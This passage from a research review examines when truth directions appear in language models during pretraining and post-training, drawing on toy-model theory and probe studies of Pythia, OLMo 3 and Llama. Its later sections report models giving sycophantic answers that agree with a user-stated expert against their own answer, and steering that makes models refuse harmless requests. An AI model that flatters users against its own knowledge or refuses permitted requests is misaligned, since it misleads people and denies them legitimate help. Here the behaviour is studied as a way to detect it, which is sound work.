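A synthetic experiment gives better evidence that the structure of the data matters. Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one dataset, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and others at most 20% of the time. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

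The researchers then tested the model on equations in which agents used an operator it had never seen them use. When the training data included a truthful group, the model completed a truthful agent's equations with true answers. When the data had no such group, it mostly completed the most truthful agent's equations with false answers, because the most similar agent in training happened to be wrong about that operator.

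These equations begin with a token that names the agent, which makes the grouping much easier than it would be in web text. Ravfogel and colleagues use data with no names or differences in style, so the only clue to whether the second statement will be true is whether the first one is.

### What it is worth to track truth

Each example in the toy data has four tokens, x, y, x′ and y′. x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A single hidden bit, T, determines whether the whole example is true. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and both are random picks from all A attributes.

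Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict y′. If it ignores T, its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. If it has worked out T from the first pair, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true examples and spread its probability evenly in false ones. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. When A is large, this gives:

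| Example | How often | Loss ignoring T | Loss using T | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (T = 1) | ρ | −log₂ ρ | 0 | −log₂ ρ |
| False (T = 0) | 1 − ρ | log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) | log₂ A | −log₂(1 − ρ) |

Weighting each saving by how often it occurs gives the average saving:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in the flip of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. At ρ = 0.5 both savings are 1 bit, so the average is also 1 bit, the highest possible value. At ρ = 0.99, a true example saves 0.0145 bits and a false one saves 6.64, so the average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.081 bits, most of which comes from the 1% of examples that are false. When most of the training text is true, tracking truth therefore reduces the model's loss only slightly.

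The calculation also suggests why memorisation should come first. Until a model has learned that France goes with Paris, it can't use "France Paris" to determine whether T is 1 or 0, so it has no basis for a truth signal.

### How cancellation and normalization produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues next asked how a network could compute T. They simplified the transformer until they could read its weights directly. Each token has its own entry in the activation on the input side (e) and another on the output side (u), where a high value raises that token's probability of coming next. Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, simply averages over all tokens so far. Training adjusts only one matrix, W, which determines what each token contributes to that average. It settles into this pattern, with all four coefficients positive:

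W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. In the first line, "France" lowers its own input entry and raises "Paris" as a prediction. In the second, "Paris" raises the input entry for "France" and lowers "Paris" as a prediction. These contributions cancel in a true pair, but in a false pair they all remain because they land on different entries.

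A small example shows the effect. All four coefficients are 1, and the parts of W that depend only on position are left out. In the activation over the second token, that token adds 1 to its own input entry, and its position adds 1 to a position entry. Attention averages over two tokens, so each contribution from W is halved.

| Entry | "France Paris" | "France Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 1 |
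| Current token, input side | 1 | 1 |
| France, input side | −½ + ½ = 0 | −½ |
| Japan, input side | 0 | +½ |
| Paris, output side | +½ − ½ = 0 | +½ |
| Tokyo, output side | 0 | −½ |
| **Length of the whole vector** | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| **Position entry after normalization** | 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71 | 1/1.73 ≈ 0.58 |

Transformers normalize activations to keep them at a standard scale. In this toy model, normalization divides the activation vector by its length. The position entry starts at 1 for both true and false pairs, but the true pair's vector is shorter, so its position entry is larger after the division. A linear probe can then separate true from false using a cut-off of about 0.64 on that entry alone.

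Before normalization, no linear probe can separate the true pairs from the false ones. The activations for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" have the same sum as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". Any linear score therefore has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it can't place both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of the coefficients.

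The same mechanism improves the prediction of y′. When the model reaches the second subject, "Japan", normalization divides its next-token scores by the length of the activation. After a true pair, the activation is shorter, so the scores are larger and the probability is more concentrated on "Tokyo". After the false pair "France Tokyo", the scores are smaller, and "Tokyo" shares the highest score with "Paris", which has a leftover positive entry.

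Within W, the link from each subject to its attribute also appears first, and the cancelling parts follow. In a simplified version, three training steps are enough to produce the whole pattern, even if every example is true. But this depends on attention staying fixed. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn where to attend and trained it only on true examples, attention shifted to the current subject and information about the first pair no longer reached the prediction. The model then had no truth signal, though making one training example in a thousand false was enough to restore it.

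### Two phases in small trained models

In a more realistic version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer transformer, including the token vectors. The data had 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. During training, they fitted logistic regression probes to predict whether an example was true, and tested them on sets with equal numbers of true and false examples. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

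The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even in false examples, where the attribute was chosen at random. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, when the model had trained on roughly a million examples, about 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, it began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false examples, as it would if it were using the signal.

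The mechanism resembled the one in the simplified model. The vectors for a subject and its attribute pointed in roughly opposite directions along their main axis of variation, so true pairs averaged out near zero. Probes did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it. The timing depended on ρ. The truth signal appeared later when false examples were rarer, which is consistent with the small incentive to learn it.

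In four of five runs, a deeper model with three layers instead computed the signal over the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject. This affects where to probe, because in the other runs the signal might be readable over only one of the two tokens.

Ravfogel and colleagues then replaced the artificial tokens with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where a person was born or which language they speak. They made a false version of each fact by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, and joined the sentences into pairs in which both were true or both were false. Transformers with several layers again memorised the facts quickly and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the last layer separated them almost perfectly.

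This replication shows that the two phases can occur in a more ordinary network trained on natural sentences. It can't show that natural text has the required structure, because the researchers built the co-occurrence into the data. They also trained each model on one kind of fact at a time, so a model could have learned a direction for "wrong workplace" that doesn't work for wrong birthplaces. A general truth direction would have to work for both.

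### Errors that are not random

False attributes in the toy data are random, but many real falsehoods are not, since people who believe a popular myth tend to give the same wrong answer. Suppose that each subject has one fixed false attribute, which always appears when T is 0. A model that ignores T then has an average loss of H₂(ρ), and one that uses T has a loss of zero. Using T reduces the loss by as much as before, so training still favours tracking it. But T now indicates which of two consistent sets of answers to give, and only their frequency distinguishes the true set from the false one in the loss.

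The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues is one such case, because each operator has one fixed false meaning. Probes on the last layer recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, for both truthful and untruthful agents. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation scored below 50%. The model apparently computed both answers and selected one based on the agent.

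In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers over the two kinds of error. Krestnikov trained small transformers on data that included each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error, then measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

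With random errors, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%. With errors from one consistent false rule, all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. Consistency may not be the only factor, because the model favoured correct answers by a few points over one false rule of a different design.

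Although Krestnikov measured preferences and did not look for a truth direction, the result suggests that the toy model's random errors make truth easier to identify than it would be in a corpus full of shared misconceptions. Ravfogel and colleagues equate the truth about a subject with the attribute that most often follows it in training. If most texts repeated a myth, the model would memorise the myth and, under their mechanism, the correction would register as false.

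### False context in Llama-3-8B

If a fully trained language model tracks whether the preceding text is true, it should be less likely to complete a sentence correctly after false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Meta's Llama-3-8B with CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. The model was about 4.6 times as likely to predict the correct language after two true sentences as after two false ones.

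They then subtracted the mean activation for false sentences from the mean for true sentences at layer 11, multiplied the difference by three and added it to the activations. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, even after false sentences. Adding this difference can therefore counteract misleading context, as the theory predicts.

There may be a simpler explanation for the drop in probability. All the sentences were about languages, so the model may just have continued a pattern of pairing people with the wrong language. A stronger test would put false statements about chemistry or geography before the sentence about languages. If these lowered the probability of the right answer by a similar amount, a general truth signal would be a much better explanation than a copied pattern.

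### The Pythia-6.9B trajectory

The evidence on timing in a real model comes from 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues joined CounterFact statements into groups of four, in which the first three served as context and were either all true or all false. They measured memorisation as how often the model's most likely next token correctly completed the fourth statement. They also measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens, and subtracted the entropy after true context from the entropy after false context. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations whether the context was true or false.

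| Step | Tokens seen | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 42B | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

For the first 1,000 steps, the model completed almost no facts, and its predictions were about equally uncertain after true and false context. All three measures then rose. Ravfogel and colleagues say the result resembles the two phases in the small models, with a jump in memorisation followed by a slower rise in the entropy gap.

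Memorisation precedes the truth signal much less distinctly in Pythia than in the small models. By step 3,000, memorisation had reached 28% of its final value, and the probe had covered 26% of the distance from guessing to its final AUROC. At step 20,000, the figures were 75% and 77%. On these measures, the truth signal grew at about the same pace as memorisation. The clearest lag is in the entropy gap, which grew by 24% between step 80,000 and the end of training while memorisation grew by only 6%.

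Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because Pythia is trained on new facts throughout, whereas the small models are trained on the same few hundred. Each fact might still go through the two phases in order, even if the averages hide this. Researchers could test this by grouping facts according to when the model first completes them correctly, then checking whether each group's truth signal appears after that point.

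The onset of the signal is also uncertain. An untrained model contains no facts, so its AUROC of 0.383 most likely reflects noise or the way the examples were divided. The score at step 3,000 is closer to 0.5 than the untrained model's score, so it is not good evidence of a signal. The signal is clear by step 20,000 (42 billion tokens, or 14% of training). With a threshold of 0.80, the onset would be at step 60,000, or 42% of training.

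Normalization is essential in the toy model, but Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that it made true and false contexts separable in Pythia. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers. These results support the broader idea that a truth signal develops as a model acquires facts, but not the toy model's specific mechanism for computing it.

### Reading the context

The Pythia probe predicts whether the surrounding statements are true, so it does not directly show whether the model can identify a single false sentence. Several false statements in a row are stronger evidence that a passage is unreliable than one is, and a model might detect this unreliability without representing which claims are wrong.

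Context affects truth directions in finished models too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested four models with three kinds of probe and found that even irrelevant context could move a sentence considerably along these directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), adding context generally increased the separation between true and false statements, and relevant context usually changed the representations more than random context. A reading for a single statement may therefore partly reflect the text around it.

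The probe may also be detecting unlikely text. CounterFact's false statements pair a subject with an attribute that seldom appears with it, so they are improbable as well as false. The Pythia test contains no negated statements like those Marks and Tegmark used to distinguish falsehood from improbability. Unlikely text could also explain the entropy gap, because any strange context could make the next token harder to predict.

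In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested whether checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus tracked truth or plausibility. They gave each model correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to label claims that sound wrong but are true, or sound right but are false. One of the true claims was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned from the examples to judge claims by how plausible they sound would label these incorrectly.

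In OLMo 3, performance repeatedly rose and collapsed during pretraining, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. This test measures answers, not activations, so a truth direction could have remained intact throughout. Still, the collapses are a reason not to assume that the gradual rise in Pythia would also appear on claims whose truth is surprising.

Widely spaced checkpoints could also miss such swings. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the example answers to a series of arithmetic problems ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of answering 4. The accuracy of OLMo 3 32B fell from 81% to zero and recovered within 40 billion tokens. For much of the run, the Pythia checkpoints in the truth test are 20,000 steps apart, or about 42 billion tokens. Near the end, where they are closer together, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 and then rose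 to 0.831. Researchers could test the public checkpoints in between to find out whether that dip was noise.

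## OLMo 3: truth probes trained on matched pairs of statements

Wording cues make it unclear when the truth signal appeared in Amber, and the Pythia probe classified the surrounding context rather than a single statement. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) largely avoided both problems by training probes on single statements in matched pairs. In OLMo 3, probe error fell during pretraining, then fell by a further 30% or so during the short later stages.

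### A million statements that differ only in the answer

The statements come from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts that each link a subject to an object through a relation. Wu and Wei chose 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, in which a subject usually has only one correct object. They wrote one sentence template for each relation and made a true and a false statement about every subject. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner ends in "United States Marine Corps".

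Both statements in a pair have the same template and subject, so a probe can't use either to predict the label. The false ending is always the correct answer for another subject in the same relation, so a probe gains little from learning which answers tend to be false. The researchers also dropped facts whose subject and object share a word, and tested the probes only on relations absent from training. For example, a probe trained on statements about military service and birthplaces might be tested on statements about marriages.

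The dataset has about 1.15 million statements, and every probe is tested on the same 36,000. Wu and Wei built it because public safety datasets were too small or too easy. On 14 of those datasets, a classifier using only words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

Some wording cues remain in the statements. A given name often resembles the full name, as "Gen'ichi" does for Genichi Kawakami, and a text classifier scored 0.85 on that relation. It scored 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another. Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set. They did not probe an untrained model, but they probed every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. First-layer scores were close to guessing, which suggests that simple wording cues contribute little overall.

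### Error during pretraining and mid-training

The researchers measure

probe error = 1 − AUROC,

which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. At each checkpoint they fitted a new logistic regression to the activation at the last token, choosing the best of five depths in the network. They averaged three runs with different training samples. These are the results with a million labels.

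| Model | Checkpoint | Tokens so far | Share of base-model training | Probe error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | step 10,000 | 42B | 0.7% | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 7B | end of pretraining (stage 1) | 5.93T | 97.5% | 0.151 | 0.849 |
| 7B | end of mid-training (stage 2) | 6.03T | 99% | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| 7B | released base model | 6.08T | 100% | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 32B | step 15,000 | 126B | 2% | 0.177 | 0.823 |
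| 32B | end of pretraining (stage 1) | 5.5T | 96.5% | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| 32B | released base model | 5.7T | 100% | 0.072 | 0.928 |

After 2% of its training, the larger model's error was already close to the 7B model's error at the end of pretraining.

The drop during mid-training is much larger than the extra tokens alone would explain. Between step 10,000 and the end of pretraining, the 7B model's error fell by an average of 26% for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, another 100 billion tokens would barely have lowered it from 0.151, but it fell to 0.105. The 32B model improved by a similar proportion, but Wu and Wei did not probe it between mid-training and the long-document stage, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated.

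The selected data are an obvious possible cause. Ettinger and colleagues added general-knowledge questions, which could teach or reinforce facts, and instruction data, which could affect how the model processes a prompt. A change in prompt processing would matter because Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message in a chat template and read the activation at the template's last token, after the statement. A model trained on more instruction data might carry more information about the statement to that position. Reading the activation at the statement's own final token as well would test this.

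OLMo 3's learning-rate schedule changed between stages along with the data, and Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice in parallel for the 32B model and merged the results. Repeating mid-training with ordinary web text on the same schedule would show how much of the improvement was due to the selected data.

### A smaller gain from post-training

Wu and Wei also probed the SFT, DPO and final versions of both models with the same template. The final version was Instruct for the 7B model and Think for the 32B model. Post-training lowered the error at every number of labels.

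| Model | Labels | Error in base model | Error after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

With a million labels, the three post-trained versions of each model were within 0.002 of one another, so SFT accounted for nearly all the gain. With 1,000 labels, DPO lowered the 7B model's error further, from 0.16 to 0.14, but did not help the 32B model.

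At 7B, post-training lowered the error of probes trained on a million labels by 0.015, about a third of the drop during mid-training. That was a 14% reduction, compared with roughly a quarter to a third for probes trained on few labels. Post-training therefore did more to make truth easier to find from a small sample than to add information that a well-trained probe could not already detect. Some of this may again reflect the chat template, which post-trained models are trained to use. Each model also had its own newly fitted probe, so the scores don't show whether the truth direction changed.

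Post-training may not always reduce error. With 100,000 labels, all seven Qwen2.5 chat models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of their base models. But two newer post-trained models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 expected of a Qwen3.5 base model that size. That expected value is extrapolated from models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the comparison is only weak evidence that post-training increased the error.

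### How labels and model size shift the onset

Error depends on the size of the model and the number of labels as well as on the stage of training. To measure this, Wu and Wei mainly used a larger probe that reads every layer and scores every token. On the Qwen2.5 base models with a million labels, its error followed

E(N) ≈ 0.15 · N^−0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 14%. The measured values ran from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. In OLMo 3 a doubling lowered the error by 11%, but that estimate rests on only two sizes.

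E(N) is the floor that a probe approaches as it gets more labels. With D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where B is a constant fitted to each model family, about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As labels are added, the fraction shrinks toward zero, and it shrinks faster in larger models.

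For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the error floor is about 0.096. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,760, so the fraction is 3,400 / 6,160, or 0.55. The predicted error is then 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.55, or 0.32, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. The same model should reach an AUROC of 0.90 with 100,000 labels, and the 72B model should reach 0.82 with 1,000 labels.

The formula's error is typically 0.03 and at most 0.115. In the measurements, the 0.5B model needed 310,000 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80, the 7B model needed 6,200, and the 72B model needed 480. The 3B model needed 3,100, half as many as the 7B model.

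These effects can move an onset from one phase of training to another. Suppose two teams test OLMo 3 7B with the simpler last-token probe and define onset as the point where AUROC reaches 0.80. The team with a million labels measures 0.71 at step 10,000 and 0.85 at the end of pretraining. If the error fell in a straight line on logarithmic scales, AUROC reached 0.80 near step 160,000, or 11% of the way through pretraining.

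The team with 1,000 labels might conclude that SFT taught the model to represent truth, because the base model narrowly fails, with 0.79, and the SFT version passes, with 0.84. With the same number of labels, however, the 32B base model already passes, with 0.85. With a million labels, the 32B model passes at the first checkpoint tested. To compare onsets fairly, researchers need to use the same number of labels throughout and check whether the onset changes when they add more.

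### Amber's early plateau

Probes kept improving over a long stretch of OLMo 3's training, whereas Qian and colleagues saw probe accuracy in Amber rise early and then fluctuate. Amber's shorter training run doesn't explain the difference. On the same straight-line assumption, OLMo 3 7B's AUROC would have risen from 0.71 at 42 billion tokens to about 0.82 at 1.26 trillion, the length of Amber's run. An improvement that large should have been noticeable in Amber if its probes were measuring the same thing.

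Amber's probes were trained on far fewer labels, but this alone probably wouldn't flatten the curve. In the OLMo 3 7B base model, cutting the labels from a million to 1,000 removes about a quarter of the probe's advantage over guessing. Most of a long rise would still be visible, although noise from a small test set could hide it.

The choice of statements is a more likely explanation. Probes may pick up TruthfulQA's wording cues early in training and gain little from them afterwards, much as Reblitz-Richardson's probes for morally charged words levelled off within 4,000 steps. TruthfulQA also asks about popular misconceptions, which web text often discusses, whereas Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects that a model may take much longer to learn about. Amber's plateau is therefore weak evidence that truth representations stop improving early. Running the matched pairs on Amber's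 public checkpoints would test this explanation directly.

### Stored facts or a general sense of truth

If the probe's error falls, the model may represent truth more clearly, or it may just have learned more facts. A probe can't reliably detect whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army if the model has learned nothing about him. Many of the facts are hard for small models. When Wu and Wei selected pairs for a separate sycophancy dataset, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct classified both statements correctly in about one in eight pairs (71,708).

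They did not measure which facts each OLMo 3 checkpoint knew. In Pythia, Ravfogel and colleagues found that memorisation jumped and then levelled off while the truth signal climbed steadily, so new knowledge may not account for all the improvement in OLMo 3. Researchers could test this by scoring later checkpoints only on facts an early checkpoint already completes correctly. If probe error on those facts still fell, the truth signal itself would have become clearer.

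The probes worked on relations they were not trained on, so they detected something more general than specific facts such as birthplaces. But all 37 templates are affirmative, so the probes may, as in the Pythia test, have detected familiar combinations of words rather than truth.

Knowing a fact and recognising a true statement of it are also partly separate abilities. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and true-or-false judgements. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, a fact known in one format was not yet available in another when the model became able to handle that other format. If all formats drew on one store of knowledge, the fact should have been available immediately.

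True-or-false judgement became reliable late in training. By then, the model could correctly judge 76% to 94% of the facts it had already learned in formats that require it to produce the answer. This high rate would fit a general ability to check most stored facts, but Elhelo and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the late date, since the model had had longer to learn the facts. They measured the model's answers, so a probe might have found the information earlier.

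A truth direction in a finished model can generalise to kinds of statements its probe was not trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with simple statements about cities also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", provided it read a late enough layer. Even a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on these factual statements. This transfer from arithmetic is hard to explain if probes detect only stored facts.

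The probes generalised poorly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was available but the first probe did not detect it. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step problems. Length may contribute to these drops as well as difficulty, because longer problems make longer statements.

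Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of dataset caused probes to fail, while a change between formal and informal language left the direction largely intact.

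The direction in OLMo 3 may therefore apply across simple facts but not to every kind of true statement. It is unknown when the direction became that general, because Wu and Wei tested the checkpoints only on affirmative facts, and the counting and arithmetic tests used only finished chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

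## Truth, refusal and confidence before and after chat training

Wu and Wei fitted a new probe to every model, so their scores can't show whether post-training changed the truth direction. Researchers can test this by applying a base model's probe or steering vector to its chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for truth and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, and made related comparisons for stored facts and confidence. Their main pairs were the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They also tested a version of each base model whose only post-training was SFT on the open Tülu data. These SFT models were trained separately from the same base models and are not earlier stages of the Instruct models.

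### Stored facts

Du and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, the kind of replacement experiment that Marks and Tegmark ran with Chicago and Toronto. They copied activations one at a time from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one about a different city, and measured log( P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ). They repeated this for every layer and token to map where a replacement pushes the answer toward "TRUE".

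The Llama base model's map correlated with the Instruct and SFT models' maps at about 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. One dataset consisted of facts from the SFT training data, so the agreement also held for facts used in post-training. Mistral's maps correlated at about 0.97 or more, except for its SFT model's map on negated translations. There, the SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements, so there was nothing to locate by tracing.

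These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps automatically agree on places that matter little in both. Individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Du and colleagues also moved activations between models. Activations from a base model almost always changed the post-trained model's answer, but activations from the post-trained model often failed to change the base model's answer. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. After post-training, the same place in the network can therefore hold a fact in a form that the base model can't use.

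### Truth directions in both models

To find a truth direction, Du and colleagues computed a difference of means over the last token of each statement, at layer 12 in Llama. They took the direction from five datasets and tested it on a sixth, first in the model it came from and then in the other models. They also used it to steer the models' "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers. For false statements, they measured

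effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before),

where D is P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), averaged over the statements. If steering raises D from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5 / 1.8, or 0.83. An effect of 1 would mean that the model now answers "TRUE" with certainty. The table shows the results in Llama's Instruct model.

| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
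|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction did about as well as the Instruct model's own. Llama's SFT model and Mistral's Instruct model gave similar results. Mistral's SFT model did no better than guessing on these statements, so Du and colleagues left it out. The evidence that SFT alone preserves the direction therefore comes only from Llama's SFT model.

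For simple facts, then, a usable truth direction exists by the end of base training and survives post-training. Negated statements, which Du and colleagues didn't include in the transfer test, complicate this. Laubrock trained probes on plain city statements and applied them to negated ones within the same checkpoint. In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the probes scored false negated statements higher than true ones, with sensitivities of −1.28 and −1.43 standard deviations. After SFT, probes trained and tested the same way scored the true statements higher, with sensitivities of +0.69 and +3.05.

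In the base models, the direction apparently tracked whether the city and country matched, regardless of whether the sentence contained "not". After SFT, it came closer to tracking whether the sentence was true. A direction can therefore transfer almost perfectly on affirmative facts even though post-training has changed how it responds to other sentences.

### Agreeing with a user against the model's own answer

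Post-training can also change how factual truth relates to other kinds of honesty. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as "Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They also built a set of what they call sycophantic lies by asking a model multiple-choice science questions, then asking each one again after a short biography in which an expert states a preferred answer. The model counts as lying if it switches from its own answer to the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert prefers the answer the model had already given.

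In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance.

Yet a single probe trained on all the sets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that models have truth directions of varying generality. A probe trained on one kind of statement would learn a mix of general and specific directions, and the specific ones can make it less accurate on other kinds.

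"Lying" may be too strong a word for the sycophantic set. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, so a model that switches may now represent the professor's answer as correct. A factual truth probe would then correctly give the switched answer a high score. The 70B model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident, which would be expected if some switches were reasonable updates. A cleaner test would use experts who openly contradict an answer that the model knows well.

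To compare directions, Ying and colleagues replaced the usual cosine similarity with one that takes account of how much the activations vary:

similarity = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb) ),

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose activations have two independent entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have an ordinary cosine of only 0.20, but their scores correlate at more than 0.99 because the second entry hardly varies. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two directions do different work.

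Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. In the Llama base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat models, this fell to 0.59 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B, and the probes' directions were less alike than in the base models. Two pairs of Qwen2.5 models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily.

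Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They didn't test whether it causes sycophancy, and the separation could equally be a by-product of training that changes how models respond to users. Their steering results also suggest that a general truth direction may matter little for behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

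### When the refusal direction appears

Post-training changes how models handle refusal much more than how they handle factual truth. Du and colleagues found that Llama's base model refused 21 of 100 harmful requests, while its SFT model refused 99 and its Instruct model 98. All three refused at most 1% of harmless requests. The researchers computed each model's refusal direction as the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two.

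They then added each direction to the activations while a model answered 100 harmless requests, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal.

| Direction added | Base model refuses | SFT model refuses | Instruct model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| from the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| from the SFT model | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| from the Instruct model | not reported | not reported | 100% |

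The SFT model's refusal direction worked almost perfectly in the Instruct model, although different developers had trained the two models on different data. The base model's direction hardly affected the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models, and report the same result for Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B.

The 85% in the middle column shows that the base direction did induce refusal in the SFT model, which fits this conclusion badly. The researchers also added each direction at its original length. If the base model's direction is shorter, it may have failed in the Instruct model because the push was too weak, not because it pointed the wrong way. Scaling all the directions to the same length would distinguish between these explanations.

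Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B Instruct with a precursor in the base model, computed from the same contrast between requests. The two directions had a cosine of 0.155, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.147 to 0.162. This is a weak but real resemblance, since 95% of cosines fell below 0.070 for unrelated directions drawn to match the spread of real activations. Noisy estimates can't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

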